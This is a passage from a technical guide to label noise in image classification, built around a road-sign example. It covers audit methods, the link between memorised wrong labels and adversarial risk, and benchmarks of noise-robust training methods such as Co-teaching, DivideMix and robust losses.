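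Group balance does not fully explain these failures. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small subsets with the same number of images from each group and varied only which images they chose. Choosing the hardest images in each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. Some of the hardest images are mislabelled or too unusual to teach the network much, and leaving out the hardest 3% recovered some of the lost accuracy in the smallest subsets.

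Scores based on distances between pretrained features rather than on the network's errors were less likely to make a subset more biased. On the more realistic datasets, they barely distinguished exceptions from typical images. But using one of these scores to choose the easiest 40% of Waterbirds cut worst-group accuracy to 37.1%.

With 20,000 photographs, the road-sign builder has little reason to discard any. If she has to discard some, she should keep all 200 exceptions and remove typical photographs at random.

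## How wrong labels damage a classifier and how to find them

The road-sign builder's fifth claim was that the single label on each photograph is right. Suppose 1,600 of her 20,000 labels, or 8%, are wrong. Both the damage they do and her chance of finding them depend on how many there are and which photographs have them.

### Three kinds of label noise

Under symmetric (or uniform) noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. A labeller who occasionally hits a random key produces this kind of noise.

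Under class-dependent noise, some classes get wrong labels more often than others, and particular confusions are common. A transition matrix lists the probabilities, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. For a labeller who confuses two signs, it might be

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.20&0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

where the first row and column stand for "stop" and the second for "no entry". With 2,000 photographs of each sign, 100 stop signs get the label "no entry" and 400 no-entry signs get the label "stop". Of the 2,300 photographs now labelled "stop", 17% are wrong, compared with 6% of the 1,700 labelled "no entry". Symmetric noise at the same overall rate would have 0.875 in both diagonal places and 0.125 in the other two.

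Under image-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the image as well as its true class. A distant or half-hidden stop sign is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one, so a single matrix of error rates between classes can't describe the errors for every image.

Label errors are harder to handle when they are concentrated in one wrong class than when they are scattered across many. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026) explains this by comparing how often a class gets its correct label with how often it gets its most common wrong one. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, the correct label is 13.5 times as common as any particular wrong one if the errors are spread evenly across the other classes (symmetric noise), but only 1.5 times as common if they all go to one other class (pairflip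 noise).

### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

Bakhshi Germi gives the estimated label error rates below for Animal-10N, a set of web images of ten easily confused animals, and for Food-101N. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) gives the estimate for Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the standard test sets by using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asking five crowd workers about each. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 labels with about 50 human votes per image. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch.

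| Dataset | Wrong labels | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST test set (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | Human check of 100 flagged images |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.54% | Human check of 275 flagged images |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.8% | About 50 votes on every image |
| CIFAR-100 test set | 5.85% | Human check of 2,235 flagged images |
| ImageNet validation set | 5.83% | Human check of 5,440 flagged images |
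| ImageNet validation set | About 12% | New labels for all 50,000 images |
| Animal-10N | About 8% | Cross-validation and human inspection |
| Food-101N | About 20% | Human check of a subset |
| Clothing1M | 38% | Images with both original and checked labels |

The 2021 figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images the algorithm did not flag. For ImageNet, full relabelling roughly doubled the estimate.

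The figure also depends on what counts as wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the ImageNet images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show none of the thousand classes. Guo compared the Volkov group's labels with an earlier human relabelling and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Road signs have official definitions, so the builder should have fewer such disputes, though she still needs a rule for photographs that show two signs.

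### How a network comes to memorise wrong labels

Networks usually fit the correct labels first and the wrong ones later. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that deep networks can memorise noise but tend to learn simple patterns first. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) showed the two phases in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end it had memorised the wrong labels.

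The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains the order. For each photograph, training pushes each class's logit by the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest) minus the network's probability for that class. Suppose 160 of 2,000 stop signs are labelled "give way", and the untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.1. The 1,840 correct labels each push the "stop" logit up by 0.9, a total of 1,656, while the 160 wrong ones each push it down by 0.1, a total of 16. The network therefore learns to predict "stop" from the features that stop signs share.

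Once the network gives every stop sign a probability of 0.92 for "stop", each of the 1,840 correct labels pushes that probability up with a force of 0.08, and each of the 160 wrong labels pushes it down with a force of 0.92. Both totals are about 147, so they balance. The network still classifies all 2,000 photographs as "stop", including the 160 with wrong labels. Training can lower the loss further only by using details that set those 160 apart, such as a particular cloud or scratch, and a large network has enough weights to do so.

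Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier separating two clusters of high-dimensional points, so they are not unique to deep networks. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) likewise found that correctly labelled examples cancel the effect of mislabelled ones early in training, and that this dominance gradually fades.

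However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones when every training step used the whole dataset, both on arithmetic tasks and on MNIST with a three-layer network. Image classifiers normally train on small batches, so it is still reasonable to expect them to fit correct labels first, but anyone who relies on this order should check it on a sample of images with known label errors.

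Memorising wrong labels lowers accuracy because the classifier can give a mislabelled image's label to new images that resemble it. Kröber and colleagues measured the loss with a ResNet-18 on two small sets of aerial and satellite images. Making 10% of the training labels wrong lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of noise. Making 70% wrong lowered it by 46 to 70 points. These losses might have been smaller with a larger dataset. Wrong labels also make unknown classes harder to detect, as described in the section on images from outside the training classes.

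### Why fitted wrong labels invite adversarial examples

Memorising wrong labels can make a network easier to attack, even if it still does well on ordinary test images. Suppose a training photograph of a stop sign is wrongly labelled "give way" and the network memorises that label. An attacker with a similar photograph of a stop sign can change it slightly to match the mislabelled one, so that the network classifies it as "give way" too.

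Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, turned this idea into a theorem. For a classifier $f$, the adversarial risk is

$$R_\rho(f)=P_{x\sim\mu}\big[\text{some } z \text{ within distance } \rho \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z)\neq f^*(x)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of images, $f^*(x)$ is the true class and $\rho$ is the largest change an attacker may make. The theorem covers two classes and has these conditions:

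- The $m$ training images come independently from $\mu$.
- Each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others.
- The classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones.
- $C$ is a closed and bounded region containing a share $\mu(C)>0$ of all images, and $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover it.
- The training set is large enough:

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

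Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial risk is at least $\mu(C)/4$. This bound does not depend on the type of classifier or how it was trained. For example, if ten balls cover a region with 80% of the images and 8% of the labels are wrong, about 7,500 training images are enough to make the adversarial risk at least 20% with probability at least 95%.

The proof works by showing that many images have a mislabelled neighbour. At least half of the images in $C$ belong to one of the two classes, so that class has a share of at least $\mu(C)/2$. Discard every ball in which the class has a share below $\mu(C)/4N$. There are at most $N$ such balls, so together they remove less than $\mu(C)/4$, and the remaining balls still hold at least $\mu(C)/4$. The chance that a particular remaining ball receives no mislabelled training image of that class is at most

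$$\left(1-\frac{\eta\,\mu(C)}{4N}\right)^m$$

With $m$ as large as the theorem requires, this is so small that, with high probability, every remaining ball contains one. Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move every image of that class in the ball to a point where the classifier is wrong.

The theorem requires far too many images to apply to the builder's 20,000 photographs. The number of balls can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, and Paleka and Sanyal calculate that even MNIST's tiny images would require a training set whose size has hundreds of digits. They also proved that the exponential requirement is unavoidable without further assumptions, because some classifiers can fit exponentially many noisy examples and remain robust. Yet earlier experiments had found the effect with 50,000 MNIST images. Paleka and Sanyal's explanation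 is that real networks tend to fit wrong labels in ways that affect a much wider area than necessary.

In theory, uniform label noise is nearly as harmful as deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker chooses which images to mislabel. Uniform noise produces at least half the adversarial risk of the worst poisoning if the permitted change to each image is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

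Human labelling errors do less harm than uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks to fit versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by crowd workers, who got about 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong. Under attack, these networks made fewer errors than networks trained with the same amount of uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. Few other images lie close to these, so memorising their wrong labels leaves less of the distribution open to attack. The builder's wrong labels are therefore probably on the distant and half-hidden signs, for which she has the fewest examples.

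*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) found a similar conflict in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. Hao and Zhang studied linear models with more weights than training examples and chose the exact fit with the smallest weights. Under certain conditions on the data, and with noise above a minimum level, the ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, while the adversarial error grows without limit.

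For a model with weights $\hat\theta$ and an attacker who can change the input by at most $\alpha$, the adversarial error is at least

$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2+R_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Fitting noise exactly requires large weights. These weights can lie mostly in directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary, so they barely affect ordinary predictions, but an attacker can choose exactly those directions. Without noise, the exact fit stays robust. Penalising large weights does not remove the conflict either: under a further condition, no strength of penalty makes both errors small. Hao and Zhang extended the first result to a simplified model of two-layer networks, but neither result directly gives the risk of an image classifier. (Adversarial training, a defence against such attacks, belongs with the choice of training settings.)

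### How to audit the labels

The early phase of training, when the network contradicts many of the wrong labels, also gives the builder a way to find them:

1. Train the classifier on the labels as they are. In every epoch, which is one pass through the training set, record the ten logits for each photograph. For 20,000 photographs and 100 epochs, this takes about 80 megabytes.
2. Score how strongly the recorded outputs disagree with each label, and combine the scores from all epochs into one number per photograph.
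3. Rank the photographs from most to least suspicious.
4. Have people re-inspect as many as time allows, starting at the top.
5. Correct the wrong labels, set aside photographs with no clear answer, and train again.

A good score for the second step is the logit margin, which Pickler and colleagues write as

$$L(z,\tilde y)=\max_{k\neq\tilde y}z_k-z_{\tilde y}$$

where $\tilde y$ is the label in the dataset. It is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the labelled class. If a photograph gets a logit of 5 for "stop" and 0 for everything else, the margin is −5 with the label "stop" and 5 with the label "give way". A positive margin means that the network prefers another class. (Some papers reverse the sign.)

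Combining epochs guards against memorisation. Suppose a stop sign labelled "give way" gets these probabilities in three epochs:

| Epoch | "Stop" | "Give way" (the label) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.35 |

By the third epoch, the network has memorised the label, and the margin is ln(0.10/0.85), or −2.1, so the photograph no longer looks suspicious. The margin computed from the average probabilities is ln(0.53/0.35), or 0.4, so by that measure the photograph still looks suspicious.

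Confident learning, the method behind the 2021 estimates for the standard test sets, estimates how many images of each class are labelled as each other class. It normally uses cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts the classes in each part with a network trained on the others. The threshold for each class is the average probability the network gives that class on images with that label. If the threshold for "stop" is 0.90, a photograph labelled "give way" with a probability of 0.93 for "stop" counts as a probable stop sign. The counts for all pairs of classes form a matrix, which the method uses to estimate the number of errors and select images to check. It assumes class-dependent noise, where the risk of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so it does not model the extra risk for a blurred photograph.

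People still have to check the labels an algorithm flags. Across the ten image, text and audio datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied, the crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors. For CIFAR-10, where errors are rare, they confirmed only 54 of 275.

### Which detection methods find the most errors

Pickler and colleagues compared the main methods by splitting each into three parts:

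- Gathering: whether the predictions for an image come from a network that trained on it or, through cross-validation, from one that did not.
- Disagreement measure: how the method compares the output with the label, for example by the loss or the logit margin.
- Aggregation: how it combines the epochs, for example by averaging or by using only the last one.

Each method selected as many images for review as the dataset had wrong labels. The benchmark measured the false negative rate, the share of wrong labels that the review misses, assuming that reviewers correct every error they are shown. A perfect ranking would miss none of the errors, while reviewing images at random would miss 91% of them when 9% of the labels are wrong.

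These are the false negative rates for five methods on image datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | CIFAR-10, 9% human errors | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the last epoch | 9.0% | 13.3% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Average logit margin | 7.1% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
| Logit margin of average probabilities | 7.2% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
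| Loss of average probabilities | 7.6% | 8.1% | 25.2% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Confident learning, by class, with cross-validation | 9.3% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 44.7% |

The logit margin of the average probabilities ranked at or near the top in most of the 17 settings, some of which used tabular data instead of images. It is a sensible default because the builder will not know in advance what kind of label errors her data contains. But whether the errors are artificial or natural matters more than which of the best methods she uses. A method that misses 7% of random flips can miss a quarter to a third of real mistakes, so results on artificial noise are a poor guide to how well an audit will work.

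Cross-validation was rarely worth the extra training. It requires several networks, each trained on less data, and their scores may not be comparable. It helped some methods on three non-image datasets where the network had already memorised many wrong labels, but averaging over epochs worked better there too. Tuning the methods on a small set of checked labels also helped little in most cases.

No ranking helps much when the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. One class in Clothing1M had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better than random selection on that class.

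Kröber and colleagues tested how cleaning affects accuracy, using three methods that remove suspicious images instead of correcting their labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, cleaning recovered an average of 2.6 of the 3.7 points lost. With half the labels wrong, it raised accuracy by 15.5 points. At 70%, the average gain was only 4.1 points and some results got worse, partly because two of the methods sometimes discarded more than 90% of the training set.

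In that comparison, confident learning found the smallest share of the wrong labels in 23 of 24 settings, but it usually gave the best estimate of how many labels were wrong. The builder could use it to decide how many photographs to review, and use the logit margin to choose which ones.

### Auditing the road signs

A random sample gives a more direct estimate of the error rate. If the builder re-inspects 500 random photographs and finds 40 wrong labels, the rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That suggests about 1,600 wrong labels among the 20,000 photographs, so she reviews the 1,600 most suspicious ones. At 15 seconds each, this takes just under 7 hours, compared with 83 hours for the full set.

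If the ranking misses 30% of the errors, which is in line with the results on natural noise, reviewers will find 1,120 wrong labels and leave 480, or 2.4% of the dataset. If they reviewed 1,600 random photographs instead, they would find only about 128 and leave 7.4% of the dataset mislabeled.

The other 480 photographs she reviews are correctly labeled, and she should keep them because many will be exceptions, such as the stop signs in front of walls.

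A label is more likely to be wrong when the predictions of several networks all differ from it. Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the ImageNet validation images where one ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label, and on 61% of those where the predictions of 66 classifiers all did. More than a third of the labels in the second group were correct, so a person still has to check them.

The review itself needs care. Northcutt and colleagues showed workers clear examples of both the given class and the suggested one, and kept a label only if at least three of five workers agreed with it. Volkov and colleagues used seven trained annotators, a shared table of class definitions and optional suggestions from models. They had expected to write the guidelines once, but new edge cases forced repeated revisions and a second pass over the images. In an earlier test, their annotators rechecked images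 where the model GPT-4o disagreed with them, and accepted its answer about half the time. A model's suggestion is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not to change it automatically.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they leave or introduce a wrong label on 5% of the 1,600 photographs, that adds 80 errors, so 560 remain instead of 480.

The builder should check all 2,000 of her test photographs by hand, which takes a little over 8 hours. If 8% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores only 92%, and the errors can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on test images with wrong labels, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the correct label less often. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images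 rose by 6%.

The errors that remain after an audit are those where the network's prediction matched the wrong label, so they are not a random sample of the original errors. They include any mistake the labeller made so consistently that the network learned it. Repeating the audit with the corrected labels may expose some of them. Finding the consistent ones requires a second person to label a few hundred random photographs from each class without seeing the first labels.

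## Training a classifier when some labels stay wrong

The audit in the road-sign example leaves about 500 of the 20,000 labels wrong, and someone with a million images may not be able to audit them at all. Researchers have therefore developed training methods that tolerate wrong labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into four families: transition-matrix correction, robust losses and regularisation, sample selection, and semi-supervised learning. The families differ in what the builder must know beforehand and in the kind of label noise that makes them fail.

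### Correcting for known error rates

Forward correction uses the transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ carries the label $j$. The network predicts a probability $p_i$ for each true class. Before computing the loss, the method converts these into probabilities for the observed label:

$$\tilde p_j(x)=\sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i(x)$$

Suppose a labeller marks 20% of "stop" signs as "no entry" and 20% of "no entry" signs as "stop". If the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 of showing a "stop" sign, the probability that the photograph is labelled "stop" is 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.74. Training uses this conversion and compares the label with 0.74. When the classifier is in use, the builder leaves out the conversion and reads the network's original 0.90.

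The conversion changes which prediction minimizes the training loss. If 80% of similar stop-sign photographs are labeled "stop", the ordinary loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.80. The corrected loss is lowest when it predicts 1, because a clean probability of 1 converts to 0.80. Each wrong label also has less influence. When the clean probability of "stop" is 0.90, a "no entry" label lowers the "stop" logit with a gradient of 0.21 instead of 0.90.

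The builder has to know $T$, which covers 90 possible confusions between ten classes. A random check of 500 photographs that turns up 40 errors provides too little data to estimate most of them. Her 2,000 hand-checked test photographs are a better source because she can compare their old and new labels, with about 200 cases per class. Other methods estimate the matrix during training. VolMinNet, for example, minimises the loss together with the volume of the shape that the matrix columns enclose. Ma and colleagues found that VolMinNet's estimation error grew sharply once more than half the labels were wrong.

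Even a perfect matrix does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels. If the network is certain that a photograph shows a stop sign but the label is "no entry", the corrected loss is 1.61. Memorising the wrong label lowers the loss to 0.22, so training still favours memorisation in a large network. A single matrix also cannot describe noise that depends on the image.

### Robust losses and regularisation

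A robust loss limits the damage from wrong labels without estimating how often each confusion occurs. The theory rests on a symmetry condition, which Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, explain as follows. A loss $L(z,y)$ is symmetric if its sum over all $C$ possible labels is the same for any logits $z$. Suppose that, with probability $q$, a random draw from all $C$ classes replaces the true label. The expected loss is then

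$$R_{\text{noisy}}=(1-q)\,R_{\text{clean}}+\frac{q}{C}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{C}L(z(x),k)\right]$$

For a symmetric loss the last term is a constant, so the classifier that minimises the risk on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones, as long as $q$ is below 1. Because a random draw sometimes picks the true class, this condition corresponds to a noise rate below $(C-1)/C$, or 90% for ten classes. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and uniform noise.

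Cross-entropy is not symmetric. Its losses for the ten possible labels add up to 45.6 for the stop sign with a probability of 0.94, but to 23.0 when all ten probabilities are equal. The mean absolute error (MAE), which for a classifier is $1-p_y$, adds up to 9 in both cases.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is hard to train with. A network with 100 classes starts by giving each a probability of about 0.01. At that point, the gradient on the labelled class's logit has a magnitude of 0.99 with cross-entropy, but only 0.0099 with MAE. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, training with MAE gave 16.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy.

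Most robust losses are compromises between the two. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) uses $(1-p_y^q)/q$, where $q$ is now a setting that moves the loss from cross-entropy (near 0) to MAE (at 1). Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a multiple of MAE to the usual loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose α-MAE, which combines MAE with a linear loss, the average logit minus the labelled class's logit. The linear part keeps pushing when MAE has almost stopped. They report these accuracies:

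| Loss | CIFAR-10, original labels | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 32.6% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 47.9% | 58.7% | 7.3% |
| GCE | 93.5% | 74.3% | 39.9% | 75.3% | 56.4% |
| SCE | 93.0% | 87.9% | 22.4% | 76.3% | 48.4% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 77.0% | 65.9% |

The gains are large for symmetric noise and almost disappear for class-dependent noise. The learning-rate schedule can matter more than the loss. On CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, α-MAE scored 42.0% and cross-entropy 45.5% when the learning rate fell gradually. When the learning rate stayed constant until the last 5% of training, α-MAE scored 65.0% and cross-entropy 49.1%.

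Regularisation methods restrict the network instead of changing how the loss treats a label. CDR, for example, identifies the weights that matter most for fitting correct labels and restricts the others, which the network would otherwise use to memorise wrong labels.

### Training only on low-loss images

Since networks usually fit correct labels first, an image with a low loss early in training probably has a correct label. Co-teaching uses this to select images while it trains two networks side by side. For each batch:

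1. Both networks compute the loss of every image.
2. Each network selects its lowest-loss images and drops a share equal to the noise rate.
3. Each network updates its weights on the images that the other one selected.

The exchange makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes, because the two networks start from different weights and get different images wrong.

Co-teaching needs the noise rate to set how many images to drop from each batch. With 8% of labels wrong, it would drop 10 images from every batch of 128. But the number of wrong labels in a batch varies by chance, here from about 4 to 16. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for assuming that every batch has the same share of wrong labels. Co-teaching also drops correctly labelled images that are difficult to classify, such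 as the stop signs in front of walls.

Low-loss selection works best when label errors are random. In tests by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-100, Co-teaching raised accuracy from 17.0% to 35.0% when half the labels were randomly wrong. When 40% of the labels were instead changed to those of similar classes, it raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 28.4%.

### Discarding the label but keeping the image

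Semi-supervised methods such as DivideMix keep the images that co-teaching would drop and discard only their labels. Before each pass through the data, DivideMix computes the loss of every training image and fits two bell curves to the losses. Images that probably belong to the low-loss curve keep their labels, and the network's own predictions replace the labels of the rest. If the network recognises a stop sign that was labelled "give way", it can then train on that image as a stop sign.

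DivideMix does not require the noise rate, but the losses must form two distinct groups, and separating them requires an extra pass through the whole dataset each time. If the network has already memorised a wrong label, that image has a low loss and keeps the label. If the network confuses two signs, its predictions introduce the same confusion into the new labels.

### How the families compare on medical images

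Most published comparisons use everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues built LNMBench to test ten methods on seven medical datasets, using a ResNet-50 and averaging three runs. They added label errors to PathMNIST (tissue from colorectal cancer slides), DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (organs in CT scans). The other three datasets, described below, have naturally occurring errors.

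The benchmark covers symmetric, image-dependent and real label noise. To create image-dependent noise, the researchers trained a network on correctly labelled images and drew each wrong label from the classes the network scored highest after the true one. The table shows accuracy on PathMNIST, whose nine classes are similar in size. The first three columns of figures are averages over the last five epochs. The last column uses the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, measured on images that also had noisy labels.

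| Method | Family | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong | 50% wrong, selected epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 86.0% | 56.5% | 15.1% | 76.3% |
| T-Revision | Transition matrix | 87.1% | 53.1% | 11.2% | 63.4% |
| VolMinNet | Transition matrix | 84.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% | 72.2% |
| SCE | Robust loss | 87.4% | 56.2% | 16.2% | 90.4% |
| CDR | Regularisation | 89.3% | 59.1% | 15.8% | 81.7% |
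| Co-teaching | Selection | 90.5% | 86.5% | 15.5% | 89.6% |
| Co-teaching+ | Selection | 92.3% | 66.1% | 20.2% | 81.3% |
| CoDis | Selection | 87.6% | 86.1% | 13.6% | 87.7% |
| JoCoR | Selection | 82.6% | 54.5% | 16.0% | 71.1% |
| DISC | Semi-supervised | 88.0% | 82.1% | 4.8% | 84.1% |
| DivideMix | Semi-supervised | 90.3% | 82.4% | 7.7% | 88.4% |

When 20% of labels are wrong, the choice of method makes little difference. At 50%, Co-teaching, CoDis and the two semi-supervised methods still have more than 80% accuracy at the end of training, while most of the others do no better than ordinary training. The gap at 50% was similar on BloodMNIST, where Co-teaching reached 86.2% and ordinary training reached 63.8%.

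At 90% label noise, every method fails. For symmetric noise this was unavoidable, because with nine classes the correct label becomes rarer than each wrong one once noise exceeds $(C-1)/C$, or 88.9%. In those tests, no method's final accuracy exceeded 10.8%, about what guessing would give.

Ma and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy in the last five epochs. Co-teaching+ and DivideMix did best under symmetric noise, Co-teaching and CoDis under image-dependent noise, and SCE and CDR under real noise. Co-teaching and DISC had the best averages across the three types of noise.

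That ranking favours methods that resist memorisation until the end of training, but stopping earlier can often prevent late memorisation. When the epoch to keep was chosen using validation images with noisy labels, SCE was the best method on PathMNIST with 50% image-dependent noise. With 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached 93.0% this way, ahead of every selection and semi-supervised method. Tests of noise-tolerant methods should therefore include ordinary training with early stopping as a baseline.

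### Unequal classes and real errors

Selecting low-loss images can remove a rare class from training. On DermaMNIST, where one class is far larger than the rest, Co-teaching finished at 73.1% accuracy with 20% image-dependent noise, below the 80.0% of ordinary training. Early on, it dropped every correctly labelled image of two small classes, and it then got none of their test images right. The network had learned those classes slowly, so their correct labels had higher losses than most wrong labels elsewhere.

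To isolate the effect of class size, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until its largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. With 20% label noise, Co-teaching was more accurate than ordinary training overall (87.6% against 82.5%) but less accurate on the small classes. CDR reached 87.1% overall and did better than ordinary training in every class. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters to a builder who cares about a rare sign.

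The three datasets with real errors are harder still. DRTiD contains 3,100 retinal photographs labelled by community health workers, with an expert consensus as the correct answer. Kaggle DR+ is a much larger set of retinal photographs. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays whose training labels came automatically from written reports. These are accuracies over the last five epochs:

| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
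|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| VolMinNet | 47.5% | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| SCE | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| Co-teaching | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| DivideMix | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| DISC with MedSSL | 57.2% | 68.5% | 40.7% |

Of the ten benchmarked methods, only SCE and CDR beat ordinary training on all three datasets. On DRTiD, even their advantage disappears with early stopping. Ordinary training reached 59.4% at the epoch chosen using noisy validation labels, more than any of the ten methods. DISC's failure on the retinal photographs is especially serious because it recognised almost nothing except healthy eyes.

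MedSSL, in the last row, is the researchers' own set of changes to semi-supervised methods. It softens the labels during the first epochs, adds the robust term from SCE and gives each class its own selection threshold. Applying it to DISC raised accuracy by 12 points on DRTiD and 14 on Kaggle DR+, though much of that gain only made up for DISC having been less accurate than ordinary training.

### When the wrong label is the plausible one

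Low-loss selection assumes that a wrong label is harder to fit than a correct one. Suppose the road-sign classes include speed limits of 30 and 80, and the labeller reads most distant 80 signs as 30. Trained on those labels, the network gives a distant 80 sign a probability of 0.7 for "30" and 0.3 for "80". The wrong label then has a loss of 0.36, and the right one 1.20. Co-teaching would keep the mislabelled photographs and drop the correctly labelled ones, so each update would further raise the probability the network gives to the wrong label.

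Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, deliberately created label errors that depend on the image. They degraded CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise, weather effects and compression, had four classifiers predict what each image showed, and used the prediction of one classifier, picked at random, as the label. They then trained new networks with these labels on either the clean or the degraded images, and measured accuracy on clean test images. For comparison, they used an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label clean images.

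| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate sensor noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
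| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

All these networks trained on the clean images. Co-teaching helped at noise rates of 10% to 20%, whatever the source of the errors. With about half the labels wrong, it gained 2.5 points when imperfect classifiers had made the errors and lost about 16 when degraded images had caused them. A builder therefore cannot tell from the noise rate alone whether low-loss selection is safe. The DivideMix results are weaker evidence because DivideMix did far worse than ordinary training even at 10% noise, which suggests the set-up did not suit it.

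Islam and colleagues say the collapse happened because the wrong labels were plausible. A dog in an image that has lost contrast can look like a black cat, so the label "cat" fits the damaged image. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Co-teaching also failed when it trained on the undamaged images, where the dog still looks like a dog.

The concentration of errors in one class probably matters at least as much. Moderate sensor noise made the classifiers label many other things as frogs. The share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of those images showed a frog. A network trained on such labels quickly learns to predict "frog" for ambiguous images, which gives the wrong frog labels a low loss. Visible damage to the images can lower accuracy further. With severe loss of contrast, Co-teaching's accuracy fell from 42.8% on clean images to 22.1% on degraded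 ones.

Most of the wrong labels left after the road-sign audit match the network's predictions, so low-loss selection would catch few of them and mainly remove difficult photographs.

### What a small clean set adds

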